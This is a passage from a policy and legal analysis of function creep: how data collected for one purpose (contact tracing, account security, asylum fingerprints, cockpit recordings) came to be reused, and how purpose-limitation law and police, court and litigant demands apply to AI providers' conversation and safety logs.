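The method is crude, and because the researchers interviewed different people each month, they couldn't track how anyone's opinion changed. Scores had also been falling since the government announced compulsory check-ins, so police access can't explain the whole decline. But opinion and uptake moved in opposite directions, which is what compulsion would produce. One respondent, a 46-year-old man, had foreseen the problem in November. He told the interviewer that the authorities might say they collected very little, but you would not know if they changed that later, "since nobody reads the terms and conditions".

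Kang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Roles of Trust in Government and Sense of Community*, surveyed 674 TraceTogether users twice and interviewed 12. People who trusted the government more had fewer privacy concerns, and worry about secondary use was most strongly tied to how transparent people thought the government was. If that is right, the two months of silence before January may have done more harm than the police power itself.

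### Luca: a clear law and a locked database

Germany's Luca app had much better protection on paper. Guests at a restaurant or concert scanned a code on arrival, and the system encrypted and stored their contact details. Both the venue and the local health office had to agree before anyone could unlock them, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022). Germany's Infection Protection Act allowed such data to be used only for contact tracing.

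Before anyone misused Luca data, an expert quoted in Science Media Center's *Luca-App* warned of the risk, citing a German saying that pigs gather wherever there is a trough. The expert noted that the Bavarian police had already used restaurants' paper contact lists for unrelated investigations in the summer of 2020.

In November 2021 a 39-year-old man lay outside a pub in Mainz with severe head injuries and died of them. Investigators looking for witnesses asked the health office for the pub's check-in data. The office obtained the details of 21 guests from the operator of the check-in app and passed them on, and the police contacted all 21. Press reports said the health office had simulated an infection to get the data.

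The story came out in January 2022. According to The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022), prosecutors admitted there had been "no legal basis" for the request and promised not to use the data further. The state's data protection commissioner opened proceedings. In LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App* (2022), he worried that the prosecutors and the health office had either not known the law or ignored it.

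The two-key design relied on the assumption that a health office would use its key only for an infection. That assumption failed when a health office wanted to help the police, although nobody broke the encryption. An AI company that splits access to its logs between two teams would be relying on a similar assumption, especially if both teams report to the same manager.

DW knew of no other case in which the police had succeeded. The operator said it often received requests from law enforcement and routinely refused them. According to a question put to the Berlin government in the city's parliament, police in Baden-Württemberg had also asked health offices for Luca data. So the limit may have held many times before and after it failed in Mainz. The app's reputation suffered anyway. Some politicians told people to delete it, and one of its developers, the rapper Smudo, called those politicians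 irresponsible.

### Twitter and the phone numbers

Twitter's case is closer to that of an AI company, because the data came from customers, the stated reason was security and the new use made money. From May 2013 to September 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts. It didn't tell them it would also use this information to help advertisers reach them, according to the Justice Department's 2022 complaint. Advertisers could upload lists of their own customers' phone numbers and email addresses, which Twitter would match to accounts. EPIC's *FTC Penalizes Twitter for Deceptively Using User Data* (2022) reports that more than 140 million people had provided a phone number or email address for security purposes.

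A 2011 order from the FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, already explicitly prohibited Twitter from misrepresenting its privacy and security practices. The conduct described in the complaint began about two years later and lasted for more than six years.

Twitter itself disclosed the problem in 2019, according to Pixel Envy's blog post *FTC Fines Twitter $150 Million*. In 2022 it agreed to pay $150 million, stop profiting from the data and notify users. Its chief privacy officer said the information "may have been inadvertently used for advertising", according to Free Speech Project's *Twitter pays $150 million settlement for breaking privacy rules*.

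The word "inadvertently" is plausible, because an engineer building a tool to match phone numbers may see a single column of numbers, with nothing to show which ones people gave for security. But if it was an accident, it lasted six years at a company already under a regulator's order, and it is hard to see why customers should find that reassuring. The penalty was about $1.07 for each person affected. A company that weighed only the fine against six years of better-targeted advertising might not be deterred much, although it would also have to consider the ban on profiting from the data and the damage to its reputation.

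The harm to security is harder to measure. A phone number helps protect an account from thieves, but users who learned that Twitter also used it for advertising had a reason to withhold it. If many did, Twitter's advertising would have weakened the protection it asked them to accept. The settlement documents don't include a count of users who removed their numbers.

### Eurodac: drift by legislation

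The EU publicly changed the purpose of Eurodac, its asylum fingerprint database. Eurodac began operating in 2003, under a regulation from 2000, to help member states work out which of them was responsible for an asylum claim. If someone applied in one country and then in another, the fingerprints would match.

In 2009 the European Commission proposed letting police forces search Eurodac, the EU's database for asylum seekers. The EU's data protection supervisor had "serious doubts" about whether this was legitimate or necessary, according to Statewatch's *Law enforcement access to EURODAC*. The Commission proposed police access again in May 2012, according to EDRi's *EDPS opinion on the EU database for asylum seekers* (2012), and the supervisor, Peter Hustinx, objected again. In an opinion quoted by The Register (2012), he argued that the data's having already been collected was no reason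 to use it for another purpose that could badly harm people. He also said the Commission had not explained why asylum seekers should be singled out.

In *Regulation (EU) No 603/2013* (2013), EU legislators went ahead and declared the information in Eurodac "necessary" for preventing, detecting and investigating terrorism and other serious crime. Police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency, gained access under specific conditions from July 2015, according to *Transforming Eurodac from 2016 to the New Pact* (2021). *Regulation (EU) 2024/1358* (2024) went further. Its title replaces fingerprints with "biometric data" and adds the purpose of identifying people who are in the EU illegally.

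None of this was secret, and an independent official argued against it at both stages. Koops's definition fits badly because no step was imperceptible. Still, the people whose fingerprints were in the database had no vote in the countries concerned, and they could not withhold their fingerprints and still claim asylum in the ordinary way. Of the two grounds for accepting a new use without consent, an open decision and an independent one, only the first was met, because the independent official could only advise.

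On the sources' own terms, I think the strongest argument against police access is that it singles people out, ahead of the complaint that it departs from the system's original purpose.

Police can use Eurodac to trace an asylum seeker from fingerprints, but not a burglar who has never claimed asylum, simply because the state already had the asylum seeker's prints.

### Cockpit recordings and confidential reports

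Airline pilots have been recorded at work for more than half a century, and they obtained limits that none of these other groups had. A cockpit voice recorder records the crew's conversation on a loop, erasing the oldest part. The loop was originally 30 minutes long and was later extended to two hours.

American law sets different limits on the recording for each party that might want it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, may not use it to fine them or take away their licences. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, may not release the audio to the public, though it publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. People suing an airline can obtain the recording only if a judge listens to it privately, decides the published transcript is not enough for a fair trial, and restricts who else may hear it. Annex 13 to the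 Chicago Convention, the international treaty on civil aviation, requires other countries to keep such recordings for accident investigation unless a competent authority finds that the benefit of disclosure outweighs the harm to future investigations.

Confidential reporting in aviation grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA flight hit a mountain on its approach to Washington's Dulles airport after the crew misunderstood their clearance. Six weeks earlier a United crew had made nearly the same mistake and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA. The FAA set up a national reporting scheme the following year, but pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

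NASA, which has no power over pilots' licences, took over the collection of aviation safety reports in 1976. Its staff remove the names and send the identifying part of the form back to the pilot. The FAA's own rules bar it from using the reports in enforcement, except for accidents and crimes, which the scheme does not cover. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid the penalty too. NASA has received well over a million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

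Many airlines also run their own reporting schemes under agreements between the company, the pilots' union and the FAA. The schemes depend on the union's continued consent. At American Airlines, the pilots' scheme lapsed in 2008 when the union and management could not agree on how far it should protect pilots from discipline. Losing the reports was bad for safety, but the threat of that loss also gives the union its leverage.

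The limits on cockpit recordings have leaked, mostly in countries where a court can weigh safety against justice:

- In New Zealand the police won access to the recording from a 1995 crash near Palmerston North and prosecuted the captain, whom a jury acquitted in 2001.
- In 2015 a Scottish judge ordered accident investigators to give prosecutors the recorder from a helicopter that had crashed off Shetland, over the objections of the pilots' union.
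- Within two days of the Germanwings crash in March 2015, the New York Times had reported from an unnamed official what was on the recording. Pilots' associations condemned the leak.

The retention period has grown too. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, nobody stopped the recorder in time and it recorded over the evidence. Congress responded that year by requiring 25-hour recorders. The reason was good and the purpose is still accident investigation, but a recorder will now hold a full day of a crew's conversation, up from the original half hour. Pilots' unions have so far been more successful in resisting cockpit cameras, which investigators have wanted since 2000.

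### COVIDSafe: making other uses a crime

Australia put the limit on its contact-tracing app, COVIDSafe, in criminal law because the app's users had no equivalent of a pilots' union. COVIDSafe worked much like TraceTogether. The government launched it in April 2020 under an interim order and replaced the order with an act of Parliament a month later.

The act made it an offence to collect, use or disclose COVIDSafe data for almost anything but contact tracing, punishable by up to five years in prison (iTnews, *COVIDSafe privacy protections now locked in law*). The maximum fine was A$63,000 per offence (Sarcevic, 2020, *Legislation passed to protect COVIDSafe app data*). It was also a crime to decrypt data on a user's phone or to keep uploaded data abroad. According to the Attorney-General's Department, a user who tested positive had to consent before any data left the phone, and the government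 had to delete the central store when the pandemic ended.

Australia also made it an offence to require anyone to use COVIDSafe, so people who lost faith in the app could delete it and still enter shops. This is the sharpest contrast with Singapore, where the government narrowed police access and then required people to use the app or a token to enter shopping malls.

The limit had some gaps. In late 2020 the inspector-general who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies reported that they had picked up COVIDSafe data while collecting other material. The act allowed such incidental collection, and the office found no evidence that the agencies had decrypted or used the data. Critics also objected that the central store ran on Amazon's cloud, which might expose the data to demands under American law despite the Australian act.

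COVIDSafe is weaker evidence that criminal penalties work than it first appears, because nobody tested the law very hard. Fewer than 800 users ever uploaded their data, so a detective would have found little worth risking prison for. Health officials found only two cases through the app that their ordinary methods had missed, and the government shut it down in 2022.

### Who wanted the data and who could refuse

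| System | Who wanted the data | Limit at the start | Position of those monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| TraceTogether | Police | Minister's promise | Could complain; soon needed it for daily life |
| Luca | Police and prosecutors | Statute and split encryption | Could delete the app |
| Twitter | Advertisers and Twitter itself | Company's promise and a regulator's order | Could leave, but did not know |
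| Eurodac | Police and Europol | EU regulation | Had almost no power to refuse |
| Cockpit recorders | Courts, prosecutors, press | Statutes and international rules | Strong unions |
| Safety reports | Regulator and employers | Rule and, at airlines, agreements | Could stop reporting |
| COVIDSafe | Intelligence agencies, incidentally | Criminal statute | Could delete the app |

In three of the four cases of drift, the police were the main party seeking the data, and each time they could cite a serious crime. More than greed for data was behind these requests. In Mainz, a man was dying and 21 people might have seen why. Any company that limits the use of its oversight logs will eventually face a case like that, and if it has not decided beforehand how to respond, it will have to decide while the police wait for an answer.

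A statute is better than a promise, but whom it restrains varies from case to case. The German statute did not stop officials who were unaware of it or chose to ignore it, and the European one could not restrain the legislators who had written it. In Singapore, the problem was a statute that overrode what the minister had said. An AI company that promises to use logs only for safety is in the minister's position, because it can stop its own sales team from using them but cannot stop a court from demanding them.

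Pilots did better because regulators needed their cooperation, which may not be true of AI providers and their users. Pilots choose whether to write safety reports, so a regulator that punished them for reporting would soon stop receiving reports. Even cockpit recorders depend on the crew to some extent, because crews can talk less. An AI oversight log records what users type whether or not they trust the company. Individual users can leave, as Twitter's could, but only if they find out how the logs are being used. Large business customers are in a stronger position, since a provider has to negotiate with them and would notice if they left. The employees whose words are in the logs usually have no part in those negotiations.

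Public anger can also work without organised bargaining. Singaporeans had no union, but a question in Parliament set off public anger that won them a law within about a month.

### Why these cases give no rate of drift

TraceTogether, Luca, Twitter and Eurodac are well known because their data came to be used for new purposes. A hotel visitor log that is used only for fire safety and then thrown away doesn't make the news. There must be many such systems, and leaving them out makes drift look more common than it is. But drift that nobody has discovered is also left out, as Twitter's was for six years, and this has the opposite effect.

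The number of known cases is roughly the number of systems, times the share that drift beyond their original purpose, times the share of those that anyone discovers. With invented figures, four known cases could come from 40 systems if 20% drift and half of those are discovered, or from 4,000 systems if 1% drift and a tenth of those are discovered. We therefore can't infer how common drift is from the number of known cases alone.

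The successes are a selected group too. People cite aviation because its reporting scheme survived, and rarely discuss schemes in other industries that collapsed before they became known. The seven cases also differ in country, decade, technology and purpose, and pilots had both a union and a statute, so we cannot separate the effects of the two.

Calculating a proper rate would require a count of every request for a system's data, including the ones refused. Singapore said its police made no use of the data for seven months, and governments rarely publish a figure of zero. When a member of Bavaria's parliament asked about police use of contact data there, the government replied that searching the files by hand would take an unjustifiable amount of staff time. The Bavarian police units it consulted knew of no cases involving Luca, but some may still have occurred.

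## Legal analysis: what purpose-limitation rules forbid and permit

Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is the closest thing to a general ban on function creep. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later process it in ways incompatible with them. A company that breaks this rule risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

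The rule achieves little if the original purpose is so broad that nothing is incompatible with it. Europe's data protection regulators wrote in a 2013 opinion that purposes such as "IT-security purposes" or "future research" would usually be too vague without more detail. The opinion was on the GDPR's predecessor, which had much the same wording. A provider that tells users only that it keeps their conversations "for safety" may therefore be breaking the rule even if it never reuses them.

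### When a new purpose is compatible

A new purpose can be compatible with the old one. Article 6(4) lists five factors that the controller, meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process the data, must consider among others:

1. any link between the old purpose and the new one
2. the context of collection, especially the relationship between the controller and the people concerned
3. the nature of the data, especially if it concerns health or crime
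4. the possible consequences for those people
5. safeguards such as encryption or pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).

The EU's Court of Justice applied these factors in 2022 in *Digi* (C-77/21). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server fault in April 2018. It copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database while it fixed the fault. It left the copy there for nearly 18 months, until an ethical hacker accessed it and told the company. Hungary's regulator fined Digi 100 million forints.

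The court explained that the factors reflect the need for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link" between the two purposes, and that the new use should not depart from what customers could legitimately expect. Repairing a customer database is closely linked to serving the customers in it, so making the copy could be compatible. But a separate rule, storage limitation, barred Digi from keeping the copy longer than the tests required. An AI company that copies flagged chats into a debugging folder could similarly comply with the law at first and later breach it by keeping the copies longer than the debugging requires, even if nobody opens the folder.

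### One flagged conversation, four new uses

Suppose the dental clinic from the earlier example is in Lyon, and the manager's flagged session is in the provider's abuse log. The provider has told customers that it keeps flagged sessions to detect and stop misuse of its service. Assume the provider is the controller of this copy. If it held the text only on the clinic's instructions, it would have no right to choose a new purpose. An engineer wants to use the session to train a misuse classifier, the advertising team wants to use it to learn the manager's interests, the clinic's owner wants it for the manager's appraisal, and a police officer has informally asked for it.

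Training the classifier has the closest link to the original purpose, because a better classifier detects more misuse. The appraisal has a weak link. It also concerns the manager's conduct, but whether someone is breaking into a system has little to do with whether they deserve a raise. Advertising has no link. For police use, the link depends on the investigation. It is close if a patient has complained that somebody opened the backup, but there is no link if the officer is looking into the receptionist's benefit claims and has heard that the log contains a remark about why the receptionist left.

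As for context, a customer might well expect a provider to learn from its false alarms, but few would expect a safety check to influence which advertisements they see or how much they are paid. The patients have no relationship with the provider and probably don't know that it exists, which counts against all four uses.

The nature of the data also counts against all four. Patients' names in a dentist's appointment records are health data. The GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a specific exception applies, and a company's commercial interest isn't one. The engineer would have to remove the names before doing anything else.

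The consequences differ more. The reviewer cleared the clinic, so the session would train the classifier to recognize harmless cases. But if the engineer carelessly used the classifier's original flag as the label, the classifier would also flag the next clinic to lose a password. An advertisement might embarrass the manager in front of a colleague. The manager could lose a job if an appraisal used a score that the reviewer had rejected, and a police inquiry could lead to an arrest.

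Safeguards are of much help only to the engineer, who doesn't need to know whose session it was. An owner appraising a manager needs to know who the manager is, and the police usually need a name. An advertiser has to be able to reach the person, even if it knows only a broad category of interest.

The regulation gives these factors no weights, so the first column of verdicts below is a judgment that a regulator could dispute.

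| New use | Compatibility test | Consent | Legal obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse classifier | Probably passes, without names | Seldom needed | None |
| Advertising | Fails | Possible, for the manager's own data | None |
| Appraisal | Fails | Seldom free | Rare |
| Police request | Passes only if it concerns the flagged misuse | Unlikely | Replaces the test |

The permission to use the session for the classifier is also narrow. If the engineer used the session to train a general model that the company sells, the link to detecting misuse would be much weaker, and the company would probably need another justification.

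### Consent and legal obligation

Consent or a legal obligation can permit a new use even if it is incompatible with the original purpose. The manager could consent to advertising based on their own words, but could not consent for the patients or the receptionist. Consent to the appraisal would carry little legal weight, because the GDPR requires consent to be freely given and an employee has reason to fear the consequences of refusing the boss.

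The second route is a law. Article 6(4) exempts uses based on EU or national law that is a necessary and proportionate way to protect aims such as the prosecution of crime. If a French judge validly orders the provider to hand over the session, it must comply, even if its engineers built the log for another purpose. The legislature and the judge, rather than the provider, decide whether the new use is justified. Under Article 48, an EU authority can recognise or enforce a non-EU court's demand for personal data only if an international agreement supports it, though a company may sometimes find another lawful basis for the transfer.

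Referrals, where the provider itself decides to go to the police, are a harder case. Under the GDPR's preamble, a company has a legitimate interest in reporting a possible crime in an individual case. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice held that sharing information with the police to prevent and prosecute crime could not, in principle, be a legitimate interest of a commercial company like Meta, because it is unrelated to the company's business. The two can perhaps be reconciled if a provider may report a credible threat it comes across while checking for misuse, but may not collect conversations in order to supply the police. On this reading, a company that refers ten users a year appears to be reporting what it comes across, but it would come close to collecting for the police if it built a special police queue for its classifier.

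### A duty to log without a limit on use

The EU's AI Act requires some companies to keep logs. Under Article 12, high-risk AI systems, including those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer (the organisation using the system) monitor how it runs.

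Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) places the same duty on deployers. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

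Most conversations in an ordinary chatbot's abuse log fall outside these articles, because a general chatbot is not high-risk by default. An "event" also does not have to include the full text of an exchange. But if the clinic used an AI system to rank applicants for the receptionist's job, it would have to keep that system's logs. The owner could also be interested in those logs because they might show how often the manager overruled the ranking.

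The three articles don't forbid the owner to look at the logs. They set out what the logs must make possible and how long they must be kept, and leave other uses to the GDPR, which continues to apply alongside the Act. Under the GDPR, using the recruitment log to appraise the manager would have to pass the compatibility test or be permitted on another ground. But the GDPR covers only personal data and has no rules specific to logs. The legislators did write specific limits on data use elsewhere in the Act, where developers may use sensitive data to correct bias in high-risk systems only if they technically restrict its reuse, don't pass it to others, and delete it once the bias is corrected.

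The six months are also a minimum. At the invented rate used earlier, there is about a 10% chance that someone will make a new demand for a record held for six months, roughly six times the chance for one held for 30 days.

American banking law shows how the protection of compulsory records can weaken. De Mello Barreto (2025) recounts in *Balancing Safety and Privacy* that the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act's record-keeping rules in 1974, partly because the Act gave the government no direct access without legal process. In 1976 the Court ruled that customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records. This left customers with little constitutional basis for challenging the legal process that was supposed to protect those records.

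De Mello Barreto suggests that a law requiring AI companies to record dangerous uses could avoid function creep by allowing the police to use the data only to prevent catastrophic harm, even if they found evidence of lesser crimes. The proposal also includes fixed deletion dates, independent boards to watch for scope creep, and a right to sue. COVIDSafe's statute had a similar ban on other uses. The proposed restriction on police use would be hard to maintain once a log revealed a serious crime such as murder.

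### What the proposed GDPR amendments would change

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed amending the GDPR. The five factors would stay the same, but companies would have to apply them in fewer cases, because further processing for scientific research would count as compatible regardless of the factors. The existing text already presumes that such research is not incompatible, so the change matters mainly because of the proposed definition of research, which covers work that supports innovation and allows it to serve a commercial interest. An AI company might then describe training a new model on old logs as research and skip the five-factor test.

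Another proposed article would let companies rely more securely on their legitimate interests when they develop or run AI systems. It concerns the legal basis for processing, not compatibility, though a company's lawyers would surely cite it on both. The Commission also proposed that information should not count as personal data for a holder who has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A contractor who received the Lyon session with the names removed could then fall outside the GDPR. These proposals would give little help to the advertising team or the clinic's owner, because both need to know who the manager is.

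### American law on broken promises

The United States has no general federal rule like Article 5(1)(b). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers or treat them unfairly, and it has acted against Twitter for breaking a privacy promise. It can also act when a company changes its promise after collecting data under it. In 2004 Gateway Learning, which sold reading courses, settled FTC charges that it had rented out customers' details after promising not to, then rewritten its policy and applied the new version to data it already held.

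The FTC has more to enforce against a company that has made a narrow promise. For example, Google's narrow commitment on Gemini API abuse data would be easier to enforce than its broad list of purposes for the Gemini app. A cautious American lawyer might therefore advise a client to promise as little as possible, while the GDPR should lead to the opposite advice.

Users can also sue. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI misled them about privacy because outside companies' staff review conversations without users' consent. The claim depends more on what OpenAI told its users than on whether human review is a good idea.

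California comes closer to the European rule. Its consumer privacy law, which also covers employees, requires a business's use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. The Lyon manager would therefore have some protection in Los Angeles, but in a state with no such law might have to rely on the provider's promises.

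### The Stored Communications Act and chatbots

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act of 1986, as reproduced by the law firm Combs Waterkotte, bars companies that offer electronic communication or remote computing services to the public from knowingly disclosing the contents of stored communications to anyone. De Mello Barreto lists exceptions for consent, for protecting the provider's rights and property, and for emergencies in which the provider reasonably believes that someone faces death or serious injury.

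If the Act covers chatbots, a provider could not pass the remark about the receptionist to another employer, or volunteer it to the police in an ordinary fraud case. The Act restricts disclosure to outsiders, so it would not stop the provider from using the remark itself or letting its own advertising team read the log. It is less clear whether a classifier score counts as "contents", which the Act defines to include information about the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. A score labelled "unauthorised access" fits that definition, but a bare 0.7 may not, and providers can give records that are not contents to private parties fairly freely.

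Whether the Act covers chatbots is disputed. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that it does, and that the government therefore needs a warrant for prompts and responses. For more than twenty years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though one end is a computer. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. An agent's affidavit for a federal warrant to OpenAI cited the Act too, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may just have copied the usual wording from an email warrant.

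The weak point is that a message to a website can be an electronic communication without making the website's owner a provider of communication services. In 2005 a federal court in New York held that letting customers send information through its website was not enough to bring the airline JetBlue under the Act. A chatbot company could be like JetBlue, because customers are communicating with it, or like a cloud service that stores and processes their documents. The second comparison seems closer to how people use ChatGPT for work, and the Act's remote computing category was written for storage and processing. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that speakers on a 2026 conference panel also thought many chatbots were probably covered, but acknowledged that a court could decide otherwise because the statute's definitions are outdated.

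In December 2026, a federal court in California unsealed most of a mass shooter's chats after finding that OpenAI had failed to show that the Act applies to ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). That finding is weaker than a ruling that the Act does not apply. If other courts go further, users could lose both the Act's warrant requirement and its protection against providers that want to cooperate with the police. The Constitution does not provide the second protection, because the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government and those acting for it.

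### What *Chatrie* changed

The Fourth Amendment protects people from unreasonable searches, which generally means that the police need a warrant. The third-party doctrine has been the main obstacle to applying it to company records for fifty years. Under this doctrine, people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they voluntarily give to a business. As of May 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) found no federal decision on whether the doctrine applies to chatbot histories.

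On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court greatly weakened the doctrine in *Chatrie v. United States*. The case began with the 2019 robbery of a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to search its Location History records for phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google eventually gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

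The government argued that Chatrie had volunteered his location by turning the service on, and that two hours of data were too little to count as a search. Six of the nine justices found that a search had occurred, one of them for different reasons. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". Nearly everything on a phone requires some kind of opt-in, so treating each opt-in as a surrender of privacy would leave little protected. The court did not decide whether the warrant was valid.

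The opinion also describes an example of function creep. Google built Location History to improve its apps and let users look up where they had been. Police first sent Google a geofence warrant in 2016. The company received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

Chat logs seem to fit the reasoning in *Chatrie* well. The majority compared Location History to emails, documents and photographs, which users regard as their own even when they are on Google's servers, and a saved conversation with a chatbot is at least as personal. Still, according to an analysis in Best Lawyers, *Chatrie* is about location and does not by itself protect the content of a prompt. The analysis instead cites *Warshak*, a 2010 appeals court ruling that the government needs a warrant for emails held by a provider. However, Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court held in *Kurtz*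 (2025) that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches. *Kurtz* came before *Chatrie*, and it's hard to see why a search query should be less private than a person's location.

Safety-only records fit less comfortably than product records, because people don't consult their own classifier scores as they might a diary. The best argument for protecting them comes from *Carpenter*, the 2018 decision that *Chatrie* relies on. It concerned records of which phone masts a handset had used. Phone companies kept these records for their own business, and most customers had never heard of them. The court protected them because they were so revealing and people could hardly avoid creating them. A long series of misuse flags might be as revealing, but one score probably isn't. The panel that Perkins Coie describes also raised the possibility that a court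 could find no reasonable expectation of privacy left in data that an AI agent passes through several outside tools, because so many companies may see it.

Even a complete victory for users would give them a warrant requirement, not purpose limitation. A judge who issues a warrant considers whether there is probable cause and whether the request is specific enough, not whether the company kept the log only to catch misuse. The digital rights group EFF therefore asks AI companies for commitments that the law doesn't impose, including to fight bulk demands in court and to warn users before complying, so that users can object.

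### Civil discovery

In an American civil case, each side can demand material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, even if someone recorded it for another purpose. Unlike the police, neither side has to suspect a crime. A company that expects a lawsuit must also stop deleting relevant records.

The Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so a litigant who wants the contents of someone's messages usually has to get them from that person. Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) discusses how the Act limits subpoenas to third parties for chatbot logs. If the receptionist sued the clinic, the receptionist's lawyer could ask the clinic for its copy of the session, but the chatbot provider could refuse to hand over its own copy. That refusal would be much harder to defend if courts decide that the Act doesn't cover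 chatbots.

When an AI company is a party to a lawsuit, the court can order it to produce its logs as evidence. In the newspapers' copyright case against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). An article in the National Law Review reports that Judge Stein rejected OpenAI's privacy objection partly because users had "voluntarily submitted their communications". The government made a similar argument in *Chatrie* and lost. But *Chatrie* limits the police, and a court managing a lawsuit can weigh privacy against relevance and protect users by removing names and restricting who sees the files.

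### The Canadian findings on OpenAI

OpenAI trained models on conversations that people had with ChatGPT for their own reasons, and Canadian regulators have investigated this reuse. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) sets out the conclusions that the federal commissioner reached in May 2026 with counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 but not logs kept for safety monitoring.

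The commissioners accepted that developing and deploying ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. They also accepted that training on users' chats served a legitimate need and was proportionate to the risk, given measures such as filtering out some identifying details. But the federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent instead of relying on implied consent, because the chats could contain sensitive information and users would not reasonably have expected them to be used for training or that human trainers might read them. Quebec's commission found that the notice to account holders was adequate but the notice on the free web version was not, and that the setting for training should have been off by default.

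Reusing data can be unlawful even when the purpose is legitimate, because nobody properly asked the people concerned. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but promised changes, including a notice to people who use ChatGPT without signing in. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada then treated the complaint as conditionally resolved, partly because public awareness of AI had changed since ChatGPT's launch, and with it people's reasonable expectations about training. Hartzog and colleagues feared that protection would shrink in this way.

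The British Columbia office has itself ordered OpenAI to produce documents related to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### Voluntary reuse and compelled disclosure

In Europe and Canada, purpose limitation restricts a company's use of logs for advertising far more than it restricts a prosecutor's access to them. A company that wants to reuse a log has to justify the new purpose by its relation to the original one, or to what people expected when they handed over the data. A court order removes most of that burden. A judge may ask whether the demand is lawful, specific and proportionate, but seldom asks whether it fits the purpose for which the company kept the log.

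In the United States, a provider with broad enough terms may be free to base advertisements on a conversation that the police could see only with a warrant. If the provider promises to use conversations only for narrow purposes, the FTC can hold it to that promise, but no promise to users can release it from a valid warrant or discovery order.

A company can limit both only by deleting its logs, since no court can obtain text that no longer exists. A preservation order can forbid deletion for as long as a lawsuit lasts. From December 2027, the AI Act will also require companies to keep logs for at least six months if they come from systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan.

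## Public records: police, courts and litigants obtaining AI conversations

Governments made 37 requests for OpenAI users' data in the first half of 2024 and 794 in the first half of 2026. Much of the increase probably reflects growth in the number of ChatGPT users rather than function creep.

### Government requests

OpenAI divides the requests into three types. Content requests, such as search warrants, cover what users typed or uploaded and the system's replies. Non-content requests, such as subpoenas, cover account details like a name, email address or payment record. In an emergency request, officials ask for data without legal process because they believe someone could die or be badly hurt.

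| Period | Non-content | Content | Emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 29 | 8 | 0 |
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| January–June 2025 | – | – | – |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The latest totals come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. The table has no figures for the first half of 2025, so the change from late 2024 to late 2025 covers a full year.

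Few people's conversations reached the police this way. OpenAI disclosed content from 11 accounts in early 2024 and 17 in late 2024. By late 2025 the number had risen to 84 accounts in six months, out of hundreds of millions of users. In that six-month period, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of 75 content requests and 146 of 224 non-content requests, but for only one of ten emergency requests, which come without a court order compelling disclosure.

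OpenAI's policy for government requests (OpenAI, 2026) requires American police to get a warrant or its equivalent for content, but only a subpoena for account data. OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses anything, unless the law forbids this or the circumstances are exceptional. The policy has no separate rule for classifier scores. OpenAI treats classifier output as metadata for zero data retention (ZDR) customers. If it did the same for government requests, police could use a subpoena to learn that a classifier had flagged someone, but would need a warrant to see what the person had written.

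The totals also exclude demands under US national security law, which companies are allowed to report only in broad ranges. OpenAI's range for late 2025 was 0 to 249, so there could have been anywhere from no such demands to more than three times as many as there were content requests.

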